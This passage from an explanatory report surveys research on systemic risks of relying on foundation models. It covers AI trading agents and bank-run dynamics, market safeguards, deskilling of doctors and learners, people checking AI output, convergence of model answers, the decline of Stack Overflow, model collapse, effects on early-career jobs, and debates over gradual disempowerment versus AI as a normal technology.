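Experimental results are mixed on whether language models follow the crowd. In 2025 the economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a well-known trading experiment with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than the people had, and herded less. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to follow others when that was profitable.

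*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares how two kinds of AI behave in a situation that resembles a bank run. Investors in a fund can take their money out early. If many do, the fund has to sell assets cheaply and those who stay lose money, so each investor has a reason to leave if the others seem likely to. Some of the investors were language models, and others used Q-learning, a simpler kind of AI that learns by trial and error which action gives the best result. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but were prone to runs. The language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports that uncertainty disrupted the Q-learning investors' behavior even though, in theory, it should have made no difference, while the language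 models handled it well.

This experiment is evidence against the assumption that putting AI in charge of money must make investors act alike. It doesn't show that language models are less prone to runs than people, because it compared two kinds of AI with each other.

Other results point the opposite way. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' readings of market sentiment correlated at 0.78, and in which language models extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. Investors who buy what has recently risen and sell what has fallen tend to make booms and crashes larger. The results may conflict because each model in the trading game had useful private information, while savers' agents may all read the same news and so have much less to disagree about. In Ezaki and colleagues' study, the drivers also all had the same tip and warning, and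 the people spread out better than the agents.

### Circuit breakers and supervision of suppliers

Stock exchanges already have a defence against sudden selling. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. This halt, called a circuit breaker, gives people time to check whether the news is true and find money to buy with. But it doesn't change anyone's selling rules, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. Smaller falls don't trigger it either, and those include most of the falls that agents caused in Kohli's simulation.

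Kohli tested measures that act earlier and apply only to agents. One limits their combined trading once it exceeds a set share of the day's volume. A tight cap reduced the worst falls by 59%, but it applied on more than half of all days, which interfered with ordinary trading. Spreading each trade over five days reduced the falls by 24%, and giving agents different thresholds for selling reduced them by 52%. Combining these two measures with a looser cap reduced the falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients, and the cap applied on only 0.7% of days. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference.

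Which measure works better also depends on the agents' selling rule. For agents that sell when prices become volatile, different thresholds produced a 65% reduction, compared with 19% for slower trading. For agents that sell after a loss, slower trading produced a 34% reduction, compared with 8% for different thresholds.

An investment firm may not want to slow down selling on its own, because if its rivals still sell immediately, its clients will sell later and at lower prices. Regulators would therefore probably have to impose slower selling on all firms.

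Regulators have made more progress on shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for financial firms' dependence on outside technology, and Britain's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect many institutions, as Raconteur explains. The EU's first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The ECB's November study calls for stronger oversight of critical providers as well as changes to market safeguards.

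Oversight of suppliers can reduce the danger from outages, attacks and bad updates, but it would do little about simultaneous selling, which can happen even when every model works as its provider intended. To anticipate such selling, supervisors would need to know how much agents buy and sell in total each day. In Kohli's tests on 80 simulated markets, an index based on those totals explained 56% of the variation in later falls, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. Regulators can't yet calculate such an index for a real market because data on agents' trades don't exist at that scale.

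## How growing reliance changes skills, work and shared knowledge

Outages, bad updates and waves of selling are sudden, but reliance on foundation models can also do damage gradually, even while every model works as its provider intended. People stop practising a skill, firms hire fewer trainees, and programmers stop answering one another's questions in public. These changes matter for premise 4 because they can remove the alternatives an organisation would need when a model fails.

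Researchers have measured some of these changes directly and inferred others from patterns that could have a different cause. A few are conjectures about the future.

### Practice and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983, when she wrote about automation in industrial plants. When a machine does the routine work, the operator watching it gets less practice, yet he has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. At the electricity supplier, staff who have only handled the few questions that the chatbot doesn't answer may never have learned the rules on disconnection, so they couldn't answer customers' questions about them in an outage.

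The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool to mark suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool. According to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a 6% drop in doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI. The fall is six percentage points, which means the doctors found adenomas about a fifth less often.

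The tool does a single job and is not a foundation model, so the study supports premise 4 only by analogy. Differences in patients or season could also explain part of the fall, because the researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and in 27.2% after they gave it up. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in Poland. The intervals overlap, so both results are compatible with a modest loss, although the two studies counted different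 growths. The Norwegian doctors may also have recovered their old habits because they had to work without the tool every time, while the Polish doctors still had it for other patients.

Patients could still benefit from the tool overall, even if doctors did lose skill. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, a detection tool raised the share of examinations with an adenoma by about nine percentage points. Suppose the Polish doctors got the same benefit, and found adenomas in 37.2% of examinations with the tool and 22.4% without it. Their patients would be better off on average than before the tool was introduced, as long as it was running in more than about 41% of examinations. But whenever it broke down, the doctors would do worse than they did before they had it. If many hospitals rented the same tool, a breakdown could lower detection at all of them at once.

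### Learning with a language model

Most of the evidence on language models concerns people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the model without warning and set three more. People who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

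That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with weak arithmetic could pass this filter by copying GPT-5's answers. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 667 new recruits, using a test without AI as the filter. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

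How people used the model seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. All the groups had done about equally well beforehand. But participants chose how to use the model, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

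Other trials used longer or more realistic tasks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. In another, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a third, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

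Better design may prevent some of this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people's later skill depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking made them leave less of it to the assistant.

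Researchers have measured worse learning in tasks that lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. The claim that experienced professionals lose an established skill by using language models is still an inference from these trials and from the study of Polish doctors.

### Checking a model's work

Many organisations rely on an employee to catch a model's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors themselves. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

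These participants let more errors through, evidently because objecting meant extra work for them. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

The type of error had a much larger effect. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. At the electricity supplier, an employee who approves the chatbot's drafts would probably notice a misspelt name but might well miss a misapplied rule on disconnection, which could do far more harm.

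Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The simulated AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a tool in real use would be. In another trial, wrong suggestions from a language model misled doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI.

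People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Sánchez reports a trial with 50 doctors in which those who had GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Experiments have measured both over-reliance and under-reliance, but nobody has measured how often either happens in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues mention that an organisation can run "reliance drills" to test whether its own staff depend on AI too much.

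### Similar ideas from similar models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models, even those from different companies, give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In one example, 25 models each gave 50 responses to a request for a metaphor about time. The responses seemed to form two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest used many different images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In a set of answers that the original researchers shared, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The models heavily favoured one idea, but there was no second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics in the paper.

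Their more important objection, as in the dispute over shared mistakes, is to the null model. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison: pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team collected answers from people, whose answers would probably also overlap, for example by comparing time to a river.

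Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers, so the narrowing comes partly from the way people ask.

A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser provides better evidence that models narrow what people write. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the assisted stories also resembled one another more. The experiment only measured this effect in short stories. Extending the result to culture as a whole requires an inference, and the fear that a hundred companies would make the same emergency plan because they asked the same model requires a further one.

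### Fewer public answers

When people ask a model instead of one another, fewer answers become public. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, everyone can read the answers, including developers who want text to train models on. A ChatGPT conversation is private, so it helps only the user and perhaps OpenAI.

In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time, which gives good evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the decline. The fall wasn't limited to poor or repetitive questions. By the end of 2025 programmers were posting only a few thousand new questions a month, compared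 with about 200,000 at the site's peak in the mid-2010s. AI isn't the only cause, because the decline had begun years before ChatGPT and many users had complained about strict moderators.

The drop in public questions has been measured, and the inference that ChatGPT contributed to it is well supported. The effect of the drop on future models is conjecture. When a new programming tool comes out, those models may have few public discussions of its faults to learn from. Providers could make up for this with official manuals and their own users' conversations, but then knowledge that used to be public would belong to a few companies.

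### Model collapse

Future models will also learn from text that earlier models wrote, and rare facts can disappear as a result. Suppose one of 1,000 documents mentions a rare fact. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fact, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new documents mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact. If the process repeats, the chance that the fact has vanished rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common facts survive, so the loss may be hard to notice at first.

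Language models can get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models, a process researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training each new version of a small language model on the previous version's output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

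Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the condition more exactly in the same year. In a simple statistical model (linear regression), the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error of the first model if each round's data replace the previous data. If developers instead keep the original data and add each round's output to it, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Tests with small language models and image generators gave a similar result, in that performance got worse when new data replaced the old and stayed stable when the data accumulated. In the example of the rare fact, the document that mentions it would still be there in every round.

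Real developers are much closer to the second case. They have copies of text from before ChatGPT, they filter what they collect, and their models have improved while the web filled up with AI-written pages. Researchers have measured model collapse in the laboratory, but a collapse of the leading models is still conjecture and looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. That data doesn't cover later events, though, so developers still need people to investigate new subjects themselves and write down what they find.

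### Early-career jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence that AI is changing who gets hired. The study used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

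Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their records than in national surveys. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT came out.

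*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses the timing of the decline to question whether AI caused it. In American unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch that November. The change closely followed interest rates, and once Frank and colleagues accounted for these, exposure to AI after the launch explained almost none of the remaining change. Because people looking for their first job often can't claim unemployment insurance, they also examined LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates had begun to enter exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT was launched.

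Higher interest rates can explain a weak job market in 2022 better than one in 2026, because the gap in the payroll records was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used end in October 2025.

Several other studies found little or no effect on workers in general:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates.
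- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use to official records in Denmark. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out any larger than 2%. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs.
- Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of American occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after the launch.

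These findings don't necessarily contradict the payroll records. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The Danish results also cover only the first two years, when the American gap was smaller. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the ECB and the OECD blame most of the weakness in youth employment on a slowing economy and a skills mismatch.

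The gap among young Americans has been measured, but AI's share of it is inferred, and economists still dispute it. There is no sign so far of mass displacement. A smaller change could still matter for premise 4, because today's trainees are the people who would check or replace a model in ten years. It is conjecture, but if firms hire a fifth fewer trainees every year, they will eventually have about a fifth fewer experienced staff, unless they find another way to train them.

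### How dependence slows correction

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, responded to the Stanford report on foundation models in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to new technology. He worried that by the time a problem becomes apparent, society may have built so much on the models that it can't start over.

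Suppose, for example, that the electricity supplier's chatbot has a flaw that costs customers £2,000 a week. In the chatbot's first year, the supplier still has its old call-centre staff and could do without the chatbot for an extra £1,000 a week, so a manager who cares about the customers' losses would switch it off. Five years later the staff have gone and doing without the chatbot would cost £20,000 a week, so the same manager would leave it running until the provider fixed it. Customers would lose the same amount each week, but for longer.

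Experience since 2021 supports part of this. Many customers can easily switch models, as the State Department and OpenRouter's customers did, so lock-in to a particular provider is weaker than Steinhardt's argument might suggest. Lock-in to foundation models as a group is plausible, but few organisations have had to do without any model, so there is little evidence either way.

### Gradual disempowerment

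*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) takes this line of thought much further. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any sudden breakthrough or any AI that seeks power. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
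2. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, competition pushes each institution to use it instead of people.
3. People then lose leverage, because a threat to strike or to leave means little to an institution that doesn't need them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers can spend money to influence the laws on replacing workers.

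The closest real-world evidence for the third step comes from oil states. Their governments depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less democratic, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. But pensioners, who no longer work, have a great deal of political influence in most democracies because they vote. Anyone making this argument has to explain why voting would stop protecting people once most of them no longer worked.

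It also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a change in society, and note that researchers have no good way to detect such a change. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a conjecture, and it is unusually hard to test because its early stages would look much like ordinary automation.

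### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for the opposite view is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They argue that AI methods may improve fast, but that adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change their procedures, training and rules. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before they saw much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will stay in charge and spend more and more of their working time directing and supervising AI.

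They also warned against measuring adoption by counting users. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

By 2026, AI use had spread faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in four years, and about half of American workers use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Use is lower in the rest of the world. At the pace Microsoft estimated for the first half of 2026, it would take a little over six more years for half of the world's working-age people to use AI.

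The evidence on how deeply organisations rely on AI fits the essay better. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and reorganised some tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in pay or hours. Large euro area banks mostly give generative AI limited autonomy. But a few heavy users account for most of what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so these general patterns can hide heavy dependence in a few places. Systemic risk depends more on whether those heavy users include firms that others can't do without than on how much a typical firm uses AI.

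The claim that people will stay in charge is harder to test. Most organisations still have a person who can overrule the model, but so could the participants in Beck and colleagues' study, and they missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. Slow institutions also help less than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a model has more time to find its flaws, but once the hospital depends on the model, removing it may take just as long.
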